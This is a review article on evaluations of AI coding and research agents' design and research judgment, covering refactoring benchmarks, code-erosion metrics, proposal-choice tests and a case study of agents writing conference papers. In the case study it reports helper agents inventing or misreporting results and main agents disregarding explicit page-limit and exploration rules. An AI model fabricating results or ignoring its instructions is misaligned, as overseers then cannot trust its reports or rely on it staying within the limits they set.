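In another project, the whole request was "Refactor routing system". The project has routing code in both its server and its web pages, and the developer had renamed things in the web pages. Sonnet 4.5 reorganised the server, GPT-5.2 removed an outdated method from the web pages, and both scored zero. A new employee given only that request, with nobody to ask, could easily have done either.

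In the third task, the developer had replaced an outside testing tool with one built into Python. Sonnet 4.5 made the replacement in 144 of 178 test files but satisfied only 16% of the rules, largely because it loaded the new tool directly instead of through the project's own file. Thillen and colleagues admit that this is "a bit harsh". GPT-5.2's score of 3% is easier to defend, because the model left all 178 files unchanged and added a workaround that kept the old code running.

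The request to improve "internal organization and naming" concerned Mockito, a testing library whose developers had split one crowded package of code into five. Both agents mainly corrected spelling mistakes in names, and neither reorganised anything. The request was vague, but that does not excuse the agents, because it explicitly mentioned organisation.

Thillen and colleagues' task selection also lowers the scores. They considered only changes that touched at least 45 files, so the developers' change is always large. GPT-5.2 changed about 630 lines when given only a focus area, while the developers had changed about 1,950 by the same count. A small, safe improvement is a defensible response to a vague request, and the maintainer who reviews it may even prefer it, but it scores close to zero here.

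Even an agent with perfect judgment would fall short of 100% if it made mistakes in execution. GPT-5.2 scored only 69.6% when it was told exactly what to do, so execution errors would probably have lowered its score on the open track by about 30 points as well. Its 7.9% on that track is therefore more fairly compared with 69.6% than with 100%, though the gap is still wide.

### Choices that agents can make but usually don't

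The plan-first results show that lack of ability explains at most part of the deficit. GPT-5.2's alignment nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.1%, when it had to write a plan before editing the code, even though it had the same information in both settings. On the task of replacing the testing tool, planning raised the share of rules satisfied from 3% to 61% for GPT-5.2 and from 16% to 81% for Sonnet 4.5. An agent that starts editing immediately seems to settle for the first easy improvement it finds.

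With the plan closest to the developer's out of five, GPT-5.2 reached 20.6%, which is 2.61 times its original score. A model that knew the developer's answer picked that plan, so the gain shows that GPT-5.2 could produce a plan closer to the developer's, but not that it could have recognised it as the best one. A person who knows what they want from a refactoring could choose among an agent's proposals in much the same way.

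Planning first raised alignment by an average of only 2.2 points across the five agents, but MiniMax M2.7's score halved. With 100 tasks, each open-track score has a margin of error between 2 and 6 points, so several of the agents' changes could be due to chance.

### Agents that have to build on their own code

A good design makes later changes easier, so researchers can test design choices without defining a single right answer. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs and then extend them repeatedly, across 36 problems with a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by grammatical structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that spreads its Python rules throughout the program at the start will have to rewrite much of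 it later, which it could avoid by keeping each language in a separate part.

The instructions describe only what the program must do and leave its internal structure entirely to the agent. The agent never sees the tests. It starts each checkpoint with no memory of the previous ones and has to work from the code it left behind.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complicated. A function is a named block of code that does one job. Its cyclomatic complexity, *CC*, counts the independent paths through it, so a function without branches has a *CC* of 1 and each "if" adds one. They give each function a mass,

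mass = *CC* × √(lines of code),

and define

erosion = (mass of all functions with *CC* above 10) ÷ (mass of all functions).

Suppose a program has one big function of 100 lines with a *CC* of 16, and ten small functions of 16 lines each with a *CC* of 4. The big function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160. Each small one has a mass of 4 × 4 = 16, or 160 for all ten, so erosion is 160 ÷ 320, or 0.5. If the agent implements its next features by adding branches to the big function until it has 144 lines and a *CC* of 30, that function's mass becomes 30 × 12 = 360 and erosion rises to 360 ÷ 520, or 0.69.

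The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as building a list by hand where one standard command would do.

None of the 15 models tested solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This scoring is strict, because a mistake at the second checkpoint also fails every later checkpoint that repeats the test. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints if tests carried over from earlier ones are excluded, and 66.8% if only the core tests count. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Programs had an average of 3.6 highly complex functions at the start and 23.7 at the end. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It used a separate, nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven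 options, although one small helper function could have handled them all.

Orlanski and colleagues compared these programs with 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby work to major frameworks. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the human projects. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs.

These differences are convincing in direction but not in size. The people and the agents were solving different problems. A step in the human histories is one saved change, which can be tiny, while a step in the benchmark adds a whole feature. The verbosity measure also uses patterns of wasteful code that come partly from habits Orlanski and colleagues had seen in agents, so it catches agents' bad habits better than people's.

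When Orlanski and colleagues' instructions listed kinds of bloat to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average. GPT-5.4 improved almost as much. Much of the bad structure therefore reflects the agents' default behavior rather than the limits of their ability. However, GPT-5.5 did worse on the tests with these instructions, passing all of them at only 9.2% of checkpoints. Programs also started out cleaner, but for every model except GPT-5.4 they lost quality at about the same rate as before.

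It is unclear whether better models will fix this. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, audited code by models of different strengths and found that the more capable ones write more bloated and more tightly coupled code. Code is tightly coupled when a change to one part forces changes in others. In Orlanski and colleagues' results, the trend depends on the developer. Erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex, through GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, to 0.49 with GPT-5.5. It rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7, and verbosity rose too.

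### How much of the design is the agent's own

The code an agent starts from also affects its designs. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 make the same 60 changes to two versions of a web application for a veterinary clinic. In the version built with Spring, a common framework, the natural way to add a rule is to add a statement to an existing function. In the version built with OfficeFloor, each rule becomes a new function that the programmer links into a chain. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor and so has an interest in the comparison.

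The agent worked on each version under five conditions, with ten runs of each:

- the bare change request
- the request plus a paragraph asking for well-structured code
- an automatic quality check that sent poor changes back for one repair
- the request plus the exact formula that would score the structure
- a review of each change by a second agent, which the first agent then acted on.

The total amount of complexity varied by only 7% to 20% across all ten combinations, depending on the measure, but its location in the code varied more. For each measure, Sagenschneider took the difference between the highest and lowest averages under the first four conditions and divided it by the overall average. On eleven measures of arrangement, this spread was 2.7 to 10 times as large in the Spring version as in the OfficeFloor version. When the agent was given the scoring formula, it arranged the Spring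 code about as well as it had arranged the OfficeFloor code without guidance. Someone who saw only the unguided Spring runs might therefore blame the agent's judgment for a structure that depended heavily on the framework and the prompt. Only the reviewing agent changed the arrangement of the OfficeFloor version, and it made that code more concentrated.

The study also casts some doubt on structural scores as a measure of good design. The more concentrated code did better on comprehension, cost and time, although the erosion score counts concentration as a defect. Sixty changes to one application may be too few for the long-term drawbacks of concentrated code to appear. But if later work is quicker and cheaper in such code, an agent that writes it has not obviously made a bad design choice.

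### When a person decides the design

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) found in *Constraint Decay* that agents often do worse once a person has settled the design, whereas agents that execute well and judge poorly should do better. Agents had to build the same web service in eight frameworks. At the loosest level of constraint, they could structure it as they liked. Stricter levels required a layered architecture, a particular database and a particular library for communicating with the database. From the loosest level to the strictest, the more capable agents' pass rate on individual test checks fell by an average of 30 percentage points (Ghimire and Damian's summary gives 27).

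The agents mostly adopted the required structure and then made mistakes inside it, for example by writing database queries that ran but returned the wrong results. Even when Dente and colleagues stopped penalising violations of the requirements, scores still fell by 28 points on average. Naming a database engine lowered scores by 14 to 19 points by itself, the layered architecture by 9, and the database library by less than 2. The mistakes were largely failures of execution, made after a person had decided on the design.

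Detailed instructions helped enormously in the refactoring tasks, where the long descriptions told the agent which of many possible changes would count as correct. The requirements in the web-service tasks instead ruled out easy solutions to a problem that the agent already understood. A service with a full database is also harder for people to build than one without, and Dente and colleagues did not measure how much worse human developers would do with the added requirements.

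Written explanations of a design seem to help. *Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2026) reports three experiments with one agent. Architecture documents made its code follow the intended design substantially more closely, and an explicit implementation plan also made the code more correct and more modular. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) compares formats for such guidance and confirms that guidance helps, using a baseline without any. According to Ghimire and Damian, structured descriptions help weaker models most.

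These experiments support the view that agents can follow somebody else's design, but they do not test whether agents could have made a good one themselves. The person who writes the document can also be wrong. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules, written for agents in open-source projects, about which parts of a program may use which others. The existing code already broke 33 of these rules on the day they were written. An agent that meets such a rule has to decide whether to follow the document or imitate the code, with no guidance from the document.

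### Design decisions that nobody reviews

In practice, people often leave the design to the agent without meaning to. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, argue that agents now make architectural decisions within seconds that a team might once have discussed for days, and that they leave no record of their reasons. If a developer types a request for a to-do app with a login, the agent picks the database, the login system and the way the app will run online, all in one go. Konrad and colleagues identify five routes by which such decisions slip in:

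- the choice of model, since different models structure code differently
- the way an agent divides a job among helper agents, which tends to become the way the program divides into parts
- default settings, which apply unless someone has written rules to override them
- templates and one-prompt generation, which settle many choices at once
- the standards through which a tool connects to other services.

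In an illustration of the effect, Claude Code built a customer-service chatbot three times, each from a different prompt. A request to answer product questions from a list produced 141 lines of code in two files. A request for answers in a fixed data format produced 472 lines in four files, with added parts for checking the format and retrying after errors. A request for a chatbot that could look up accounts and pass customers to a person produced 827 lines in six files, including a database.

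Konrad and colleagues call this an illustration, not experimental proof, and it is weak in some respects. The three prompts asked for different features, so the programs were bound to differ, and there is no evidence that the agent chose badly. Still, the person who asked for account look-ups did not ask for a database to store the chatbot's state, and may not have known that they now had one to secure and maintain. The agent's choice may be sensible, but nobody else has considered it, as with the download link in the invoice example.

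### A compiler and a browser

Two projects from early 2026 show agents making thousands of such decisions. In the first, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of agents build a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. Thillen and colleagues report that the agents produced 100,000 lines of working code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They also report that Chris Lattner, a well-known compiler engineer, examined the code and found it rigid and inefficient, without the abstractions a human designer would have used to keep it manageable.

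The second project was a web browser, including the engine that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. The agents made notable progress early on but then effectively stalled, because they could no longer extend the code they had written. This resembles the decline that Orlanski and colleagues measured in much smaller programs. But no human team built the same browser from the same instructions for comparison. The stall could also have come from the size of the code or the difficulty of coordinating many agents, and not only from poor design.

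## Tests of choosing between proposals and research ideas

When a project like the browser stalls, it is hard to tell whether the agents made bad decisions or carried out good ones badly. A choice test separates the two because the experimenter supplies the options and the model picks the best one without building anything. The score therefore depends on judgment and on the knowledge and careful reading behind it. The test's weakness is its answer key, because experts often disagree about which option is best.

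### Choosing a fix before anyone writes it

Some open-source projects offer a bounty for fixing a bug. Several developers write proposals, and a maintainer picks one. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 265 of these decisions. Each proposal restates the problem, explains its cause and outlines a fix, and the model has to pick the one closest to what the project adopted.

In *SWE-Manager* (2026), Tan, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 picked the right proposal 44.15% of the time, or 47.20% when it could also read the project's code. Qwen3-8B, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, was right 34.72% of the time. After the researchers trained it on maintainers' choices from other issues and the reasons for those choices, it reached 53.21%.

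These scores need a baseline, because a random pick is sometimes right. The test has 39 cases with two proposals, 61 with three, 36 with four, 57 with five and 72 with six or more. Someone who picked at random would therefore get about

(39/2 + 61/3 + 36/4 + 57/5 + 72/6) ÷ 265 = 27%

of them right, or slightly less if some cases have more than six proposals.

SWE-Lancer also has 198 tasks in which an agent must repair the fault itself, and tests decide whether it succeeded. GPT-5 repaired 48.5% of these with a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. That is close to its raw score for choosing, but guessing helps much more with choosing, because a random patch would almost never pass the tests. A common way to allow for guessing is to calculate (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance), which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. On that scale GPT-5 gets 23% for choosing, or 27% with access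 to the code, so it seems about half as good at choosing as at building. The trained model gets 36% for choosing.

This supports the split claim only weakly, because a patch passes if it works, whatever approach it takes, while a choice counts only if it matches the maintainer's. If three of five proposals would have repaired the fault, a model gets no credit for picking either of the two the maintainer didn't choose. As with the refactoring tasks, there is also no human score to compare with GPT-5's.

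The trained model's result shows that the proposals contain enough information to get at least 53% right, so GPT-5 missed something in them. It may have lacked sound engineering judgment, or just knowledge of the habits of maintainers on projects like these. The task was harder with more options, and the trained model's accuracy fell from 74% with two proposals to 39% with six or more. On the most valuable issues, worth over $2,000, GPT-5 with access to the code did best, at 52%.

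### What maintainers' choices rest on

A maintainer's preference is a useful standard only if it rests on reasons others could apply. Tan and colleagues looked for such reasons in a random sample of 339 discussions from 2,852 issues with bounties. Two of them independently recorded the main reason for each choice and agreed in 92% of cases.

| Main reason | Share of cases | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
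| Risk and safety | 42.8% | A small change that is easy to check and unlikely to break anything |
| Depth of the fix | 29.2% | Removing the cause and not only the symptom |
| Maintainability | 16.2% | Fitting the project's engineering constraints |
| Other | 11.8% | Matching what the product's designers expect |

The two most common reasons often favor opposite choices. In the invoicing example, raising the time limit on the export is the small, safe change, while building the spreadsheet in the background removes the cause. A maintainer might sensibly prefer the first the day before a release and the second a week later. In all 339 cases, the maintainer compared the proposals with one another in the context of the issue, so a fixed checklist would not have reproduced the choices.

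The sample includes only issues where the reviewer gave a clear reason, so it probably makes maintainers look more principled than they are. Even so, in 14 cases the maintainer broke a tie by speed of delivery. A model that reads only the technical arguments may have no way to get those right.

### Choosing between research proposals

A maintainer's choice eventually leads to code that somebody can test. Most research proposals never reach a testable result, so a test of research taste has to rely more on opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Baig did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

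The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for the program. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted it, such as why defenses that do well on a benchmark fail against new attacks. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering reduced each set to three. This left 135 proposals for 45 questions, with about 200 to 250 words in each proposal.

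Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the results, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that met these conditions, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

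To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared each answer with the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set it. These researchers agreed with the answers 77% of the time. The figure could have been as low as 70% or as high as 82%, depending on which pairs the cap removed.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. The newest model tested was Opus 5, from July 2026, so later models may do better.

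A model that guesses on all 92 pairs has an expected score of 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92), or 5.2 percentage points. About 95% of guessing models would score between 40% and 60%, a range that includes nearly every model in the test. The average score of the 19 models is 52%. Fable 5's 60% means about 55 correct answers. A single guessing model has about a 4% chance of doing that well, but if all 19 models guessed independently, the best would do that well about half the time.

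It is therefore uncertain whether any of these models has research taste in this sense. The evidence for a gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is stronger. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, although the real uncertainty is larger than calculated because some proposals were used repeatedly.

Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest when it compared two proposals, and from 46% to 58% when it rated them one at a time. This pattern would be surprising if Fable 5 were only guessing, but both increases come from the same 92 pairs, so the second adds less evidence than it seems to. None of the other models clearly improved in both settings.

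### Answering the question instead of judging the idea

Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals answered the same question, choosing correctly in 31% of those 18 pairs, compared with 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues attribute this to the models' bias toward the proposal that answered the question more directly. The models' instructions, like those for the researchers, told them to judge the idea itself. According to an automatic classifier, directness was the main reason in 42% of the models' explanations for pairs that shared a question and 5% of those for other pairs.

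When the team hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 shared-question pairs. That is a very small sample, but the result fits the classifier's findings. Models learn in training to answer what someone asks. This helps them carry out instructions, but it may hurt their judgment when the better project is the proposal that follows the question less closely.

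The models also seem to weigh qualities differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their ratings of importance, but those ratings hardly predicted the researchers' preferences. Their ratings of novelty predicted the researchers' preferences better, but the models gave novelty almost no weight when choosing.

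### How noisy is the human standard?

The 77% figure describes clear cases. In the full set of first opinions on proposals for the same question, two researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all levels of confidence. It reached 68% only among judgments that researchers were strongly confident about after the discussion, and 83% when their scores also differed by at least two points.

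A simple model shows what this does to a test. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Agreement of 53% means that *a* is about 0.62, so even a perfect judge would match an answer key based on first opinions only 62% of the time. We could hardly tell good judges from bad ones with such a key. Agreement of 77% means that *a* is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would score 87% on the filtered test.

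The models' scores can be corrected by the same reasoning. A model that picks the better proposal with probability *m* matches the key with probability *ma* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*). Fable 5's score of 60% then corresponds to picking the better proposal 64% of the time, compared with 87% for a researcher, so errors in the answer key explain little of the gap. A more direct check by Baig and colleagues supports this conclusion. On the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers agreed with the key, Fable 5 scored 64% and Kimi K3 57%.

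The assumption that researchers err independently is doubtful, because people who trained in the same programs may share mistakes. All ten researchers came from two AI safety organizations, and one of them supplied the answer counted as correct for about 40% of the pairs. A model could score poorly partly because its choices don't match that person's preferences.

In transcripts of the discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. In 21%, researchers weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. But in 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Some of the noise is therefore ordinary error that more time might have removed. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, and a commenter on *TASTE* doubts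 that the test provided enough resources for a considered opinion.

The result still favors the view that models have weaker research taste than experienced people, at least when the better proposal is fairly clear. It doesn't cover the close calls that the filtering removed, where the researchers could not agree.

### Research ideas that people carried out

Research agents also have to come up with ideas. In December 2025 Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals, chosen from 40, in a real selection round for the fellowship. The selectors did not know a model had written them. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Two proposals are too few for a general conclusion, and the ranks again measure only what selectors thought of a written plan.

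In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experienced researchers and had each carry out one idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper, which experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

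This design holds execution roughly constant because people from the same pool carried out both the human ideas and the model's. If an agent had carried out the model's ideas, a poor paper could have come from the agent's work rather than the idea. The study assigned ideas at random, so skilled researchers could not pick the better ones. They could change details such as datasets and sample sizes, but not the proposed method. Reviewers rated the two groups of papers almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality.

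Other experts had already scored the same ideas on paper. The average scores out of ten before and after the work were:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

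The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures when judged as written proposals, but lower on all four after the projects were carried out. The most secure finding is that the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more. The final gap is less certain, because none of the differences is statistically significant if each idea counts once. Most become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence.

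The reviews suggest why the scores fell. Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some of the model's ideas were also impractical. Reviewers had liked one that involved asking native speakers of many languages to rate a system's answers, but the researcher used a language model instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticized the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped human evaluation in this way from six of the model's ideas and from none of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores for the model's ideas still fell significantly more than those for the human ideas.

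Researchers spent an average of 113 hours executing the human ideas and 94 executing the model's, perhaps by chance or because weak ideas gave them less to pursue. The model is also several generations old, and the study covers only prompting methods. The study clearly shows that this model was better at writing ideas that impressed experts than ideas that worked, but not that its ideas were reliably worse than those of the human experts.

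### A narrower range of ideas

A model's ideas might each be good but all be of the same kind. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the range of ideas from people and models. They took 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked each model to propose a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then labelled every human and model idea by the gap it addressed and the type of method it used.

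The models proposed connecting existing work much more often than people did. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of their ideas, depending on the model, started from the claim that separate lines of work needed to be connected, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Between 22.5% and 38.7% of the models' ideas combined existing approaches as their method, compared with 5.1% of the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one main action, "integrate" accounted for 34.2% of the ideas from two of the models but 2.35% of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely as these models to propose replacing one specific part of an existing method.

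Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were slightly more specific than the human ideas and used less stock phrasing, but they still leaned heavily towards bridges. Summaries of the full papers didn't help the two models that received them. Turning on reasoning raised the share of bridging ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But reasoning improved Fable 5's choices between proposals, so its effect may depend on whether a model is choosing proposals or generating ideas, or on which model it is.

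The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human ideas survived experiments, peer review and the researchers' own doubts, while the models' ideas are first attempts. Researchers may also think of many ideas that connect existing work, then drop most of them. Asking a model to find gaps across a handful of papers also encourages it to connect them, although Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other wordings of the prompt. The study doesn't measure which ideas would work. A laboratory that wants one good project may not mind that its agent favors syntheses, but one that asks for a hundred projects will get much less variety than it might expect from that many.

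### Small decisions in research work

Researchers also make many smaller judgments, such as whether a dataset is still valid or whether an instruction is mistaken. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built AARRI-Bench, a benchmark of 82 tasks that test such judgments. Researchers wrote the tasks by hand from their own experience with agents, aiming to make them easy for people and hard for agents. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the scaffold mini-SWE-agent, completed 68.3%. The same model completed 62.2% in Claude Code, so some of the failures depend on the scaffold.

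The results by category do not fit the claim that agents execute well but judge poorly. "Mindset" tasks require independent judgment, such as disagreeing with an instruction or recognizing a dead end, while "hands-on" tasks involve coding, data processing and setting up experiments. The best agent completed 76.9% of the mindset tasks and 57.1% of the hands-on ones. Of the 16 model-scaffold combinations, 15 did better on mindset tasks than on hands-on tasks.

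This is weak evidence against the claim, because the percentages correspond to 10 of 13 tasks and 8 of 14. Wang and colleagues didn't match the categories for difficulty, so the hands-on tasks may simply be harder. A third category, "context", also requires judgment, such as telling a real advance from work designed to please reviewers. The best agent completed 64.7% of those tasks, between the results for the other two categories. The overall score doesn't measure research ability, because the task writers were looking for things that agents get wrong.

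### Agreement with experts and being right

When a model disagrees with experts about an idea, either may be wrong. The experiment by Si and colleagues is a rare check on the experts, because they scored the same ideas before and after anyone had tried them. If experts can recognize a good idea on paper, the ideas with higher scores before the trial should also tend to have higher scores after it. The correlation between the overall scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. For excitement about the model's ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that most excited reviewers on paper tended to get lower excitement scores once tried. With so few ideas, each figure could be off by 0.4 or more, and random variation in reviewers' scores pushes correlations towards zero. Still, even perfect predictions of the first scores would have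 been little help in identifying which projects would succeed.

In a software test, too, closer agreement with maintainers did not lead to more repairs. Tan and colleagues had three models write proposals for each of the 198 repair tasks. A "manager" model picked one and combined the best parts of all three into a new plan, which an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash then carried out. The agent repaired 48.5% of the faults without a plan and 55.6% with plans from either the specially trained model or GPT-5, although GPT-5 had agreed with maintainers much less often. The repairs made with GPT-5's plans were worth more, $86,625 compared with $69,875.

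When the agent instead followed the trained model's chosen proposal unchanged, it repaired 46.5%, slightly fewer than with no plan. The choice test always included a correct proposal, but here all three could be wrong, in which case even the best choice would fail. The model helped by improving the proposals, which a test of choosing cannot measure.

Another kind of test replaces expert opinion with a later outcome. *TastyBench* has models predict from summaries which of two papers will gather citations faster. Frontier models did badly, and the benchmark's creators conclude that the models do not have superhuman research taste. But its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research, since a paper can also become popular because its topic is fashionable or its authors are well known.

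Nobody has carried out the 50 proposals in the AI safety test, so when Fable 5 prefers one that the researchers rejected, its answer counts as wrong even though that project might have turned out better. The researchers judged each proposal as a four-month project for two people, so carrying out all 50 would take about 33 person-years.

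## Case studies of long research projects

A choice test ends when the model picks an option, but in a real project each result may change what is worth doing next. Researchers have read agents' logs from a few such projects to see where the agents went wrong.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies, using a method they call shadow evaluation. A research team with an unpublished paper gives an agent the paper's main question, then grades the agent's own paper like a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the problem.

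The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. For the first question, a team that included David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute asked whether a language model's personality can be divided into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. For the second, a team that included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto asked for a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate on new data. The detector had to work without the correct answers for the new data and use something particular to this type of model.

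One agent worked on each question, using Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each agent had $3,000 for model calls, additional GPU credit, a virtual machine and full web access. The agents originally had five days, but both finished with drafts that their own AI reviewer rated a weak reject, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. The researchers also repaired a fault in OpenClaw and asked each agent to make its paper more readable.

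Africa gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a reject. Its agent had picked five traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words from fixed lists. Nguyen gave the detector paper 1, a strong reject. Its agent had tried several signals from inside TabPFN, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen knew from experience that those signals fail, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap".

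The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and collected reviews of their drafts from websites and email. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the detector agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught each error before the final draft.

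Twelve of the study's coauthors made predictions before seeing any results. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about specific mishaps expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but no agent did. Seven expected an agent to report its results selectively, but the logs showed no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments. When asked what would cause a failure, seven of the 12 chose poor creativity or judgment, and only one chose execution. Even people who expected judgment to be the weak point underestimated how well the agents would execute.

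### Plans abandoned early and money left over

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five problems: poor judgment of what a publishable paper requires, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions.

The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results and settled on it after five hours. The detector agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper about why they had failed. The agents rejected ideas based on small or artificial datasets that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. They also tried their most ambitious ideas first, so rejecting ideas too easily left them with the least interesting ones.

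Both agents could check their spending and the clock at any time, but they spent only about 35% to 40% of their budget for model calls. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how much a person can do in an hour and don't account for an agent's ability to reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

### Simple rules that the agents broke

Both agents broke clear rules that an agent with good execution should have followed, even if its judgment was poor. NeurIPS papers may have nine pages of content, and both agents ran onto a tenth, which was enough for a rejection without review. Keeping to nine pages takes no research taste, and a short program could check it. Both agents also exceeded the length limit for the abstract. Each had one paid review from refine.ink, the strongest AI reviewing tool available to it, and one agent never used its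 review.

The exploration rule is less clear-cut. The instructions required 48 hours of exploration before any writing, but allowed a helper agent to waive the remaining time if it rated the exploration sufficient. Stopping early therefore also involved judgment.

The agents acknowledged the rules early on and ignored them later. Kirgis and colleagues think the rules got lost when the scaffold condensed the record of earlier work to make room for new text. The fault in OpenClaw may have contributed, because it forced the session to restart 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personality run, losing some context each time. But the agent with fewer restarts did not follow the rules noticeably better.

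### Recognizing a fault and acting on it

Each agent could send its draft to a reviewer, a helper agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews contained many of the experts' main criticisms:

| Paper | Expert's criticism | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The traits seem hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and unusually easy to tell apart |
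| Personality | The word-list measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic, not the trait |
| Detector | A few failed attempts cannot support a general claim | Six failed statistics do not rule out every other method |
| Detector | The paper adds little to earlier work | The result largely confirms what people already expected |
| Detector | The agent rewrote a rival method instead of using the public code | The comparison relies on the agent's own versions of rival methods |

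The reviewer was more lenient than the experts, and it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones without ranking them. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

The agents did act on some criticism. After its paper scored 3 out of 10 in a first review, the personality agent ran harder tests that the reviewer had asked for, and a later test of a rival method overturned the paper's main claim. On the extra day, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. But neither agent abandoned its approach and started again. Each could have given the question to a helper agent with no memory of the failed attempts, and both routinely used helpers for other purposes.

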